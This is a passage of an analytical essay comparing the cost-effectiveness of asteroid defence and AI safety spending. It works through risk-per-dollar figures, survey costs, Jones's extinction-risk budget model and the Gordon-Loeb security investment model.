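The size of the gap also depends on what counts as AI safety spending. Lee suggests spending safety money on measures such as protecting AI companies' networks against hackers and paying companies to adopt promising but expensive safety methods. Companies already have commercial reasons to do some of this. Counting all of it would give a much larger total than counting only alignment research.

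A range from $100 million to $2 billion allows for growth and a broader definition. The upper end, ten times Lee's higher figure, is only a guess.

### Risk per dollar

The table uses spending figures of $530 million a year for asteroids and $200 million for AI. "Before surveys" refers to the 3,000 expected deaths a year implied by the frequencies Chevalier quotes, and "after surveys" refers to Boslough's estimate of 100 deaths a year. The last two columns divide each AI figure by one of the two asteroid figures.

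| Risk | Expected deaths a year | Expected deaths per $1 million of annual spending | Multiple of asteroids before surveys | Multiple of asteroids after surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, before surveys | 3,000 | 5.7 | 1 | |
| Asteroids, after surveys | 100 | 0.19 | | 1 |
| AI, low (0.27 percent per decade) | 224,000 | 1,100 | 200 | 5,900 |
| AI, middle (0.64 percent) | 526,000 | 2,600 | 460 | 14,000 |
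| AI, high (1.5 percent) | 1,260,000 | 6,300 | 1,100 | 33,000 |

On the low estimate, risk per dollar is 200 times higher for AI than for asteroids before the surveys, and 5,900 times higher after them. On the high estimate, it is 1,100 and 33,000 times higher. If NASA has halved the asteroid risk, as Chevalier guesses, the multiples would be twice those in the fourth column, or 400, 920 and 2,200.

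Most of the gap in risk per dollar comes from the size of the risks. The world spends about three to five times as much on asteroids as on AI safety, if Lee's range is right. But even if the two budgets were equal, AI would still have about 75 times as much risk per dollar, on the low estimate, as asteroids had before the surveys.

The choice between the two asteroid figures matters more than the choice between the low and high AI estimates, because the asteroid figures differ by a factor of 30 and the AI estimates by less than a factor of six. Risk per dollar should be calculated from the remaining risk, so the last column is closer to the right comparison, unless Marks is right that large comets make up much of that risk.

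Other assumptions could shrink the gap. If spending on AI risk is $2 billion a year, every multiple falls by a factor of ten. When NASA's budget for planetary defence drops in 2028, asteroid risk per dollar will almost double, which would halve the multiples if nothing else changed. Even with both changes, AI still has about ten times as much risk per dollar, using the low AI estimate and the asteroid risk before surveys. On those same risk estimates, the gap would close only if the world were already spending about $40 billion a year on AI risk.

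Other assumptions would widen the gap. The multiples would be ten times larger if an AI catastrophe killed everyone, twice as large if AI spending were at the bottom of Lee's range, and about eight times larger if the whole risk fell within the next decade.

The gap can disappear for someone who thinks the surveys on AI risk are badly wrong. If an expert believes that an AI catastrophe is as likely as an impact that could end civilisation, at 1 in 700,000 a year, the expected toll from AI is about 1,200 deaths a year. That is 5.9 per million dollars, almost the same as the 5.7 for asteroids before the asteroid surveys. Compared with Boslough's figure, AI would still have about 30 times as much risk per dollar. Whether the gap exists depends partly on how much weight a planner gives to sceptics, and its size does not show whether an asteroid is cheaper to deflect than AI is to make safe.

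### What happened to the 2026 budgets

In September 2025 Chevalier wrote that Congress and the president had "maintained planetary defense spending in 2026 budgets while reducing expenditures on AI risk". The claim about planetary defence held up. NASA requested 2.5 percent more for planetary defence than it spent in 2024, even though it proposed cutting planetary science as a whole by about a third, from $2.76 billion to $1.89 billion. Congress then gave NEO Surveyor $34 million more than NASA had requested. Planetary defence is popular, which may have helped. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey cited by Chevalier, 60 percent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9 percent thought NASA should not do it.

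The claim about AI is harder to check because Chevalier did not name a programme or give a figure. The main federal body concerned with the safety of advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards.

In the 2026 law, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Up to $10 million was for expanding NIST's AI work through the center. NIST's total budget rose by $392 million to $1.85 billion, though most of that is unrelated to AI risk.

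Lee puts the 2024 budget of the center's predecessor at $10 million. If the new money adds to the center's existing budget, its funding has grown. If it replaces that budget, funding is flat at best, because "up to" sets only a maximum. Either way, the law does not show the cut that Chevalier described, though she may have had other programmes in mind.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress would still have to provide the money through its annual spending bills, which for 2027 had stalled by November. The most that Congress set aside for 2026 to expand the center's work was about 3 percent of US spending on asteroids that year. NIST's $55 million for all AI work was about 16 percent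 of that spending.

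## Can the gap be explained by how cheaply each risk can be reduced?

### A break-even test

A gap in risk per dollar can be sensible if money does much less to reduce the larger risk. The reduction in risk from the next dollar equals the risk per dollar already spent multiplied by elasticity, which is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending. If AI has 1,000 times as much risk per dollar as asteroids, the next dollar does equal good on both only if AI risk is 1,000 times less elastic.

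Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent over ten years and the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact is 1 in 700,000 a year. Suppose also that the two would do equal harm and that the world spends the same amount on preventing each. Over ten years the asteroid risk is 1 in 70,000, so the AI risk is 700 times larger. Equal budgets are then right only if the AI risk is 700 times less elastic, meaning that the same percentage increase in spending reduces it by a percentage 700 times smaller. If 10 percent more money cut the asteroid risk by 5 percent, it would have to cut the AI risk by only about 0.007 percent.

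On the actual figures, AI has 200 to 1,100 times as much risk per dollar as asteroids had before the surveys, and 5,900 to 33,000 times as much as they have now. The present budgets are right only if the elasticities differ by the same factor. All of these factors exceed the hundredfold range Kwa thought likely for solvable problems.

Annual figures may exaggerate the gap, though, because asteroid work stays useful for decades. An orbit that astronomers measure this year will still be useful in 50 years. Some AI safety research may last as long, but methods that suit today's systems could be obsolete in a year or two. If a year of asteroid spending protects people for 50 years and a year of AI safety spending protects them for one, the multiple of 5,900 falls to about 120. It would be fairer to compare what each kind of spending achieves over the same long period.

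### What asteroid money buys

In an asteroid survey, astronomers find an object, work out its orbit and, in almost every case, conclude that it will miss Earth. The expected loss falls because people have learned that the object is harmless, not because its path has changed. The survey saves lives only in the unlikely case that astronomers find an asteroid on course for Earth and somebody can deflect it or protect people from the effects.

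Newberry's working draft *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021) puts this into a formula. Expected lives saved equal the chance of an impact, times the deaths it would cause, times the chance that advance warning would prevent them. For asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres wide, Newberry used a 1-in-5,000 chance of impact per century, 1.9 billion deaths and, as a placeholder, a 1-in-20 chance of preventing them. These figures give 19,000 expected lives saved for about $600 million of spending on surveys, or $31,600 per life.

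Under the formula, detection and deflection are also worth more together than apart. Newberry wrote a year before the DART mission changed an asteroid's path. If a successful test raised the chance of preventing the deaths from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2, the same surveys would have saved ten times as many expected lives, at about $3,200 each. Without a catalogue of asteroids, a deflection system would have no known targets. Chevalier thinks safely deflecting an asteroid with several years' warning may eventually become almost certain to succeed, but probably is not yet. DART's target was only big enough to destroy a city, and AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* says current technology may be unable to deflect an object big enough to cause human extinction.

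Estimates of how much the surveys have reduced the risk agree fairly well. The 2009 paper *Detection of Earth-impacting asteroids with the next generation all-sky surveys* cites one by Harris.

| Source of estimate | Expected deaths a year before surveys | Expected deaths a year after | Share retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boslough | 3,000 | 100 | 97 percent |
| Harris | 1,100 | 80 | 93 percent |
| Newberry | 3,800 | 160 | 96 percent |

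The last row converts Newberry's chances per century into deaths per year. *Asteroid Detection*, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also cites less than 100 deaths a year for the remaining risk. *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, a report for NASA by Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), projected 180 casualties a year by 2023. Boslough's 100 is therefore probably right to within a factor of two, and Chevalier's guess that the danger has halved greatly understates the reduction if it is meant to cover all the surveys since the 1990s.

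These estimates assume that undiscovered asteroids resemble known ones. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) supports this, because estimates of impact frequency have changed little since the 1950s even though many more asteroids have been found. The paper does not rule out a rare class of objects that every survey has missed. Its simulation followed 5 million orbits and produced three impacts, or 4 in a billion per object per year. For the roughly 25,000 near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide, that is one impact every 10,000 years. This is twice the frequency Chevalier uses for a local disaster, but three impacts are too few to show whether the difference is real.

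### What is left to buy

Most of the remaining risk comes from large objects. Stokes and colleagues attributed 95 percent of it to impacts that would disrupt the global climate, and about 5 percent to regional damage from smaller ones. Newberry notes that if the best population models are right, astronomers have found every near-Earth asteroid wider than a kilometre. In that case, the remaining risk from such asteroids comes mostly from the chance that the models are wrong.

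Experts disagree more about comets. Stokes and colleagues put them at about 1 percent of the total risk and thought money would do more good finding asteroids. Newberry thinks comets may be as dangerous as all the remaining large asteroids. The two estimates are closer than they look if "total" means the risk before the surveys, which was 3,000 deaths a year. One percent of that is 30 deaths a year, compared with Newberry's 160. Both expect comets to be much harder to catalogue than asteroids, because comets spend most of their time far from the Sun.

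The cost of further progress rises in large steps. When NASA was spending about $4 million a year, the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) described what three larger budgets could achieve.

| Annual budget | What it would buy |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Existing surveys, radar observations and some research, but never a catalogue of 90 percent of objects over 140 metres |
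| $50 million | The same, plus a ground-based telescope that could finish that catalogue by 2030 |
| $250 million | Backup surveys, possibly from space, and a mission to test deflection |

A $30 million budget, halfway between the lower two, might have bought little more than the $10 million one. The committee also concluded that nobody could define an "optimal" programme that everyone would accept, because people could reasonably weigh the goals differently.

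NASA is now paying for a larger step, the NEO Surveyor space telescope, which will cost $1.2 billion and is on track to launch as early as autumn 2027, according to The Space Review. It will detect the heat of asteroids instead of reflected sunlight, so it can find dark ones and search closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* reports that astronomers have found fewer than half of the asteroids wider than 140 metres. According to *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (2023), the telescope should make rapid progress towards finding 90 percent of the hazardous ones and measure their sizes.

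Stokes and colleagues estimated that systems of this kind would cost between $750 million and $2 billion, take 9 to 25 years to complete the catalogue, and reduce the remaining risk from 180 casualties a year to fewer than 80. They valued the 180 casualties and the associated damage at $757 million a year, so avoiding 100 of them is worth about $420 million a year. If warnings always led to a successful response, even the $2 billion system would repay its cost about five years after the catalogue was complete. If warnings led to a successful response only half the time, it would take about ten years.

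However, extra money for NEO Surveyor may do less good than the telescope itself, because once Congress has paid for the whole instrument, another million dollars may buy almost nothing until the launch. The drop in spending that NASA projected for 2028 suggests that the telescope is nearly paid for. After that, a planner should ask whether the next large item, such as a comet search or another deflection test, is worth its full price.

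Newberry estimated that finding the last large asteroids would cost about $1.2 billion, or $75,000 per life saved. That figure assumes that humanity could stop every impact it saw coming. The estimate for past surveys assumed it could stop only one in 20, and on that assumption finding the remaining asteroids would cost $1.5 million per life. If the chance of stopping an impact were even, the cost would be about $150,000. Finding these asteroids is therefore probably worse value than the past surveys were, but even $1.5 million per life is well below the $10 million that US agencies will spend to avoid one expected death.

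### The price of an American life

Chevalier worked backwards from what governments have spent. She first put the yearly chance that an impact destroys the United States or a substantial part of it at 2.4 in a million without any defence. This figure adds the 1-in-700,000 chance of a civilisation-ending impact to 2 percent of the 1-in-20,000 chance of a local one, since the country covers about 2 percent of the Earth's surface.

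Over ten years the risk is 2.4 in 100,000. If the work since 2015 has halved it, the reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 saves about 4,100 expected lives in a population of 340 million. Chevalier generously put the cost at $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she took from Jones. If returns are constant, the next $3 billion would save lives at the same cost, and the United States should spend much more.

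Returns probably diminish, but more spending could still be worthwhile. If each $3 billion halves the remaining risk, the next halving would save half as many lives as the previous one, at $1.5 million each. The two after that would cost $2.9 million and $5.9 million per life, and a fourth would cost $11.8 million, which is above the benchmark. On this assumption, the country should pay for three more halvings, or $9 billion of work.

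The calculation makes asteroid defence look cheaper than it was. By 2015 astronomers had already found most of the large asteroids, and *Surveys, Astrometric Follow-up & Population Statistics* (2015) described the risk of an unexpected globally devastating impact as mostly retired. Spending after 2015 cannot be credited with that earlier reduction. If the earlier surveys had cut the chance of a civilisation-ending impact to a twenty-fourth of its previous level, as Newberry's figures imply, and left the local risk unchanged, the same $3 billion would have saved about 1,800 American lives at $1.7 million each, still less than a quarter of the benchmark.

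Other choices lower the price. Chevalier counted only ten years of benefit from a reduction she called permanent, and she left out everyone outside the United States, who would also gain from the protection even if an American planner may value their lives less. She concluded that spending is probably low by the standards governments use for other risks, even allowing for diminishing returns and the continuing cost of watching the sky.

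Asteroid defence may therefore be underfunded too. AI's higher risk per dollar is a reason to give AI a larger share of whatever the two receive together, unless AI risk is far less elastic, but not to close a telescope that saves lives at $1.7 million each when other government programmes pay $10 million per life. Both budgets could grow with money from those programmes.

### What AI safety money would have to achieve

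AI safety has no equivalent of the asteroid catalogue, which lets astronomers compare the number of large asteroids they have found with the estimated total and work out how much of the danger is gone. Nobody can count the ways an advanced AI system might go wrong, so a researcher who fixes one cannot tell whether she has removed a tenth of the risk or a millionth. Chevalier calls the technology for dealing with asteroids "substantially better and better-defined" than the technology for reducing AI risk.

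We can still calculate how small a reduction in risk AI spending would need to achieve to be as effective as asteroid spending. The table again counts an AI catastrophe as 820 million deaths.

| Asteroid spending to match | Cost per expected life | Chance of preventing an AI catastrophe that $1 billion must buy |
|---|---|---|
| Past surveys, 1 in 20 impacts stopped | $31,600 | 1 in 26,000 |
| Last large asteroids, every impact stopped | $75,000 | 1 in 62,000 |
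| Last large asteroids, half of impacts stopped | $150,000 | 1 in 123,000 |
| Last large asteroids, 1 in 20 impacts stopped | $1.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

The second row is the most demanding comparison for new spending, because the past surveys have already been done. The superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 percent. To match the asteroid spending, $1 billion would have to lower that risk to about 2.128 percent, a relative reduction of less than 0.1 percent.

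Suppose the world would otherwise spend $200 million a year on AI safety for ten years, or $2 billion in total. Another $1 billion is a bit more than half a doubling. If a doubling removed only 1 percent of the risk, the bottom of the range that Kwa considered likely, the extra money would remove about 0.6 percent. That is eight times the reduction needed to match asteroids on this most demanding comparison. If nine-tenths of the extra money were wasted, the two would be roughly equal.

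The result reverses for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is as unlikely as a civilisation-ending impact. At 1 in 700,000 a year, the risk by 2100 is about 1 in 9,000, and $1 billion would have to remove 15 percent of it. Few people would expect that from an increase of half a doubling. For that person, asteroids may well be the better use of money, but this is because she thinks AI risk is small, even if she doesn't think it is especially hard to reduce.

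### Borrowing a price from asteroids

AI Impacts tried to estimate the cost of reducing AI risk by looking at better-understood risks. It used the National Research Council's figure of $250 million a year for an asteroid programme and assumed that the programme would prevent half of all extinction-level impacts. If the chance of such an impact is 1 in 100 million a year, the programme would reduce the probability of extinction between 2015 and 2100 by 0.000043 percentage points. At that rate, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would cost $58.1 billion a year. For climate change, the same method gave about $1 billion to $11 billion a year using geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and $1.3 trillion to $3.5 trillion a year by cutting emissions.

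The scaled asteroid figure of $58.1 billion is for removing 0.01 points of extinction risk. That is impossible, because the whole extinction risk from asteroids over the period is about 0.000086 points, less than a hundredth of that amount. The price is high because the risk is tiny, even though $250 million a year would halve the risk.

The answer depends on which of these facts carries over to AI. Suppose the extinction risk from AI is 1 percent. If each hundredth of a point costs $58.1 billion a year, halving the risk costs $2.9 trillion a year. If a given amount of spending cuts AI risk by the same proportion as it cuts asteroid risk, halving AI risk costs $250 million a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 11,000, about as large as the gap in risk per dollar that they would need to explain.

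AI Impacts gave reasons to expect early spending to reduce AI risk more cheaply than its scaled estimates suggest. Those estimates cover complete programmes, including the expensive later stages, whereas little work had been done on AI risk and the first steps may achieve the most. Some reductions in risk might cost almost nothing, such as an agreement between developers not to race each other. A budget can also be a poor measure of effort, because a government that negotiated such an agreement might spend less on AI safety than one that failed to.

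### Can the field use more money?

Besides network security and subsidies for expensive safety methods, Lee suggested that a larger AI safety budget could pay for:

- grants to universities and independent researchers
- teaching people about the risk, though Lee admitted that experts disagree about what to teach
- a reserve fund for an emergency shutdown of AI, to compensate workers and buy out businesses that depend on it

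Some of Lee's suggestions can absorb money faster than others. Suppose a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing. Then $200 million pays for 400 researchers and $2 billion pays for 4,000, and it would take years to find and train the additional 3,600. Companies can buy security equipment and computing much faster. A reserve fund can take any amount at once, but it reduces risk only if a government is willing to order a shutdown and can tell when to do it.

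Lee made these suggestions after a commenter objected that AI alignment lacked a plan of work to spend money on. "Concrete plans translate into a budget", the commenter wrote. Lee had earlier argued that having no proven solution is not a reason to spend little, using the example of a country whose enemies develop drone swarms that can destroy its tanks and ships. Every defence the country has tried fails. Lee thought the country should not cut its military budget just because its experts disagree about what to do, since money determines how many capable people are looking for an answer.

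The analogy supports funding research, but a country without a working defence would be foolish to buy 10,000 copies of a failed one. It should pay for many small trials and keep enough money in reserve to expand one that succeeds. For AI, this supports a budget that rises quickly from a low base and then depends on results. Lee's demand that the AI and military budgets be proportional to the risks doesn't follow, because a mature army can spend its next billion on equipment it already knows how to use.

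### When the money may do nothing, or do harm

Lee's defence is arithmetically correct, since an even chance of success still leaves half the expected benefit. A much lower chance could justify the same decision. If AI spending, when it works, has the same elasticity as asteroid spending, AI is the better choice as long as its chance of working exceeds 1 in 200, using the asteroid risk before the surveys, or 1 in 5,900, using today's risk. Even at the higher threshold, an official who thinks the problem is probably hopeless can still prefer AI unless she is more than 99.5 percent sure that it is.

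The defence weakens if the danger is greatest where money helps least. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is easy, the risk is 0.2 percent and extra spending removes a tenth of it. If it is hard, the risk is 4 percent and the same spending removes a thousandth of it. Multiplying the average risk of 2.1 percent by the average cut of about 5 percent gives a reduction of 0.106 percentage points, but the true expected reduction is 0.012 points, about nine times smaller. A ninefold error would not close a gap of 5,900, but it would matter much more if the gap were closer to 200 and AI money were also less effective for other reasons.

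A more serious problem for Lee's argument is that extra spending could raise the risk. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 10 percent chance of raising it by a tenth. The expected cut is then 4 percent. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected cut is zero, and if an increase is more likely, the best budget for that kind of work is nothing. Raising the estimate of AI risk does not solve this problem, because it increases the expected harm as well as the expected benefit.

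Safety money could do harm by speeding up AI development. A method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and publicity about the power of AI may attract investors. Lee replied that safety funding is so small that new money would increase it by a much larger proportion than it would increase spending on capabilities. Lee estimated capabilities spending at $200 billion to $600 billion, so adding $1 billion to each budget would multiply alignment funding several times over and raise capabilities spending by at most 0.5%.

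Lee also assumed that safety and capabilities are in a race, in which quadrupling alignment spending does at least as much good as halving capabilities spending. Raising alignment spending from $200 million to $1.2 billion would then be equivalent to cutting capabilities spending by a factor of about 2.4. To cancel the benefit, the extra $1 billion would have to draw in about $290 billion of new capabilities spending, starting from $200 billion. That is implausible for a grant programme, but Lee had no evidence that quadrupling one is worth as much as halving the other. Comparing dollars also misses the most worrying case, in which one discovery by a safety team speeds up everyone else's work without any new investment.

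The harm probably varies by project. Protecting a company's network doesn't make its AI more capable, but research on making systems more useful and obedient might. A funder who worries about acceleration would do better to choose the projects least likely to cause it than to treat all AI safety spending as equally risky.

Asteroid defence raises a similar worry. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that developing the ability to move asteroids too early could be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves, since a country able to push one away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Aiming an asteroid at Earth would be much harder than making it miss, and other countries could try to stop the attempt. Surveys carry no such risk because they only find and track asteroids.

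### Spending now or later

People who expect spaceflight to keep getting cheaper have a further reason to postpone large deflection systems. Suppose a system costs $10 billion today and would prevent 80 expected deaths a year, half of the remaining risk Newberry estimates. Waiting ten years would mean 800 more expected deaths, a loss of $6 billion at Chevalier's value of $7.5 million per life. Waiting is better if the price falls by more than $6 billion, or by somewhat less if the unspent money earns interest.

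If surveys show that no known large asteroid will hit Earth for a century, a planner can safely wait to build an interceptor until astronomers find one that will. This reasoning fails for comets and undiscovered asteroids, which could arrive before anyone had time to build the interceptor.

With AI, the world may not have time to wait. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) mainly argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early. If returns are logarithmic, the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total work people will do before they need the answer. If the world spends $200 million a year on AI safety and the danger arrives in five years, the total is $1 billion. If it arrives in 50 years, the total is $10 billion, and an extra dollar today does only a tenth as much good.

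Cotton-Barratt compared work that would help if human-level AI arrived by 2035 with work that would help if it arrived between 2035 and 2085. He collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute and used the medians.

| Quantity | Comparison | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI arrives in the period | Soon ÷ later | 0.22 |
| Usefulness of work done today | Soon ÷ later | 1.5 |
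| All work done before AI arrives | Later ÷ soon | 10 |
| Work done up to 2015 | Later ÷ soon | 3 |

If today's work has no effect on how much others do later, work on early AI is 3.3 times as valuable as work on late AI (the product of the top three figures). Early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI, but extra work on it was more valuable because so few people would have had time to prepare.

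Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1 percent increase now leaves the field 1 percent larger for as long as it grows. The relevant figures are then the chance of arrival and the work already done. They multiply to 0.66, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable, mainly because of the people it brings in. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

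More than half of his early period has now passed. If early and late arrival were equally likely today and the other medians still held, the models would give 15 and 3, and both results would support preparing for early AI. The other medians have probably changed, since many more people work on AI safety than in 2015. Estimates of the total work at the time also ranged from 1.4 to 30, which moves the answer in the model without growth from 0.46 to 9.9, so changing this estimate alone could reverse the conclusion.

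Timing affects which AI projects to fund as well as how much to spend. Cotton-Barratt cites an argument by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, that people should do more to build up a field early on and leave more of the direct research for later. Training researchers can take decades to produce results, so it is a good investment if AI arrives late but a poor one if it arrives in five years. Someone who expects AI soon should spend more now on problems that existing researchers can work on, even though that does less to increase the number of people who could use a larger budget later.

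## How should the total budget change as the estimated risk grows?

The rule for dividing a fixed budget doesn't determine how large the budget should be. If a government can also take money from ordinary consumption, it should keep adding to the budget until the next dollar reduces expected loss by only a dollar. Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied this reasoning to the risk that AI causes human extinction and arrived at a budget thousands of times larger than today's.

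### One risk, one period

In Jones's model, a typical American receives an income over a single period, which lasts ten years in the main version. She divides it between consumption and measures against extinction. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or never does. The more she has spent, the lower the chance of extinction, and if she survives she enjoys the rest of her life. She should spend until the pleasure she gives up with the last dollar equals the value of the extra chance of survival that it buys. This condition can be written as

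s ÷ (1 − s) = e × r × v

where s is the share of income she spends on prevention, e is the elasticity, r is the remaining risk, and v is the value of her remaining life as a multiple of her yearly consumption. The left side is spending relative to consumption.

Jones first put rough lower bounds into the formula. American consumption was about $56,000 per person in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption. He used 1 percent as a reasonable benchmark for the extinction risk over two decades, and thought it plausible that 1 percent more spending would cut that risk by at least 0.01 percent. Multiplying 0.01 by 1 percent by 180 gives spending of 1.8 percent of GDP.

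If the elasticity stayed at 0.01, doubling the risk would almost exactly double the best budget, so the total would grow in proportion to the risk. But in the full model, the elasticity changes as spending rises. Jones assumes that no amount of spending can remove half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, which would reduce a 1 percent risk to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP would reduce it only to 0.625 percent. Giving up consumption also hurts people more when they have less of it left.

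### How the best budget responds to risk

The table gives Jones's main results. The rows for 0.25 and 4 percent apply his equation to risks that he did not list.

| Extinction risk with no spending | Best spending, percent of GDP each year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0 | 0.1 percent |
| 0.25 percent | 0.6 | 0.24 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 8.3 | 0.39 percent |
| 1 percent | 15.8 | 0.67 percent |
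| 2 percent | 23.2 | 1.20 percent |
| 4 percent | 30.4 | 2.24 percent |

Below a risk of about 0.24 percent, the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar reduces the risk by an amount worth less than a dollar. Doubling the risk from 0.25 to 0.5 percent multiplies spending by 13, doubling it again to 1 percent multiplies spending by 1.9, and doubling it from 2 to 4 percent raises spending by less than a third. Spending is close to proportional to the risk only between about 0.5 and 1 percent.

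The size of the harm affects the best budget in the same way as its probability. Halving the value of a life to $5 million gives a best budget of 8.3 percent, the same as halving the risk. Jones also tried valuing one future generation the size of the present one, which triples the value of avoiding extinction and raises the best budget at a 1 percent risk from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

### Paying for all ten years

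These budgets are too large for the risks beside them. At a 1 percent risk, each person gives up 15.8 percent of consumption, or about $8,800, every year for ten years. She pays $88,000 in total to lower her chance of dying from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The budgets are too large because Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. The figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper, and Jones repeated the main results in slides that August. The abstract of his published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

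If all ten years of spending count as a cost, each budget is optimal for a risk ten times as large. The best spending is 8.3 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk, 15.8 percent at 10 percent, and zero below about 2.4 percent. Someone who accepts the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 percent and expects the danger within a decade should still want a very large programme, but someone who accepts Jones's own figure of 1 percent should want none.

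But the zero comes from the curve he chose, a smooth one fitted to spending on the scale of a whole economy, which would miss any cheap first steps. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so on his assumptions the first $1 billion would remove about 0.001 percent of the risk. Even at the bottom of Kwa's range, an extra $1 billion over ten years would remove about 0.6 percent. If that is right, the first $1 billion against a 1 percent risk would save about 20,000 American lives on average, worth $200 billion.

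Suppose the effect of spending on risk has a constant elasticity, so that each doubling of spending removes the same share of the remaining risk. Suppose also that the world spends $200 million a year and the remaining risk is 1 percent over ten years. Counting only American lives, the expected loss is $34 trillion. If each doubling removes 1 percent of the remaining risk, the best budget is about $46 billion a year, or 0.15 percent of US GDP. If each doubling removes 10 percent, the best budget is about $180 billion, or 0.6 percent. On these curves the best budget never falls to zero, and doubling the risk multiplies it by 1.98 in the first case and 1.83 in the second. So Jones's percentages depend on an accounting slip, but the case for spending hundreds of times more than today holds without it, provided that money reduces risk about as well as Kwa expects.

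### Effectiveness and the hump

In Jones's model, the best budget first rises and then falls as prevention becomes more effective, meaning that spending a year's GDP would eliminate a larger share of the removable risk.

| Removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | Best spending, percent of GDP each year | Removable risk eliminated at that spending |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 7.2 | 15 percent |
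| 50 percent | 15.8 | 67 percent |
| 80 percent | 12.5 | 87 percent |

These figures are for his 1 percent risk, or a 10 percent risk if all ten years count. As in Brunet's model of security grants, the budget is small both when spending does little to reduce the risk and when a little spending is enough. It is zero when effectiveness is below about 15 percent. Two officials who agree about the risk and both come to think prevention is more effective could therefore disagree about whether to raise or cut the budget, if their earlier estimates of effectiveness were on opposite sides of the level at which the budget peaks.

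The best budget keeps rising, instead of peaking, as the removable share of the risk grows. It rises from 5.9 to 15.8 to 20.8 percent as that share goes from 20 to 50 to 80 percent, because each dollar removes more risk. Someone who argues that "AI safety is tractable" could mean either quantity, but only an increase in the removable share always favours a larger budget.

Because nobody knows these quantities, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The extinction risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0 to 100 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent. When he let the risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent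 of GDP, and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 13 percent.

If every year of spending counts as a cost, a rough calculation gives a best budget of zero in more than four-fifths of the first set of runs and about half of the second. The average budget across runs also need not be the best choice for a government. Each run finds the best budget for someone who knows the risk and how effective spending is, but a government has to choose one budget before it knows either.

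### A ceiling from computer security

Companies face a similar problem when they decide how much to spend on protecting data. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a firm that would suffer a known loss if attackers got into its files. Each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a successful attack by less than the one before, and the firm should spend until the last dollar cuts the expected loss by a dollar. For two broad families of curves relating spending to the chance of a successful attack, they found that the best budget never exceeds 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss and is usually well below it.

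They also found that the best budget need not rise with vulnerability, the chance that an attack succeeds when the firm has spent nothing extra. In an example using one of their curves, a breach would cost $1 million, an attack is certain, and each $100,000 of spending multiplies the chance of a breach by the original vulnerability. A firm that starts at 50 percent gets to 25 percent with its first $100,000.

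| Vulnerability | Expected loss | Best spending | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 percent | $100,000 | $36,000 | 36 percent |
| 50 percent | $500,000 | $179,000 | 36 percent |
| 80 percent | $800,000 | $260,000 | 32 percent |
| 90 percent | $900,000 | 0 | 0 |

When the chance of a breach is 90 percent, the first $100,000 lowers it only to 81 percent, which reduces the expected loss by $90,000, less than the amount spent. The firm with the largest expected loss should spend nothing, because on this curve very exposed files are also very expensive to protect. Gordon and Loeb concluded that a firm may do better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable files. This result depends on the assumed curve, and on their other curve the best budget rises with vulnerability throughout.

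The 37 percent ceiling does not always hold either. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but have a best budget of up to 50 percent of the expected loss, and almost 100 percent when he relaxed one technical condition. The best budget can be this large when enough spending eliminates the threat. Suppose a $90,000 lock would eliminate an expected loss of $100,000, and every dollar towards it removes the same share of the danger. The firm should then pay the whole $90,000.

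Jones's curve has the same exponential form as one of Gordon and Loeb's, so once all the costs are counted, spending should not exceed 37 percent of the value of removing the removable part of his risk. At a 1 percent risk, that value is about 60 percent of a year's consumption, which limits total spending over the decade to about 22 percent of one year's consumption. His 15.8 percent a year adds up to 158 percent over the decade, about seven times that limit.

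Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for disasters. It assumes a firm that cares only about average outcomes, which they said is unrealistic when the loss is catastrophic. A society that would pay extra to avoid ruin could sensibly spend more than their ceiling, and even more than the full expected loss.

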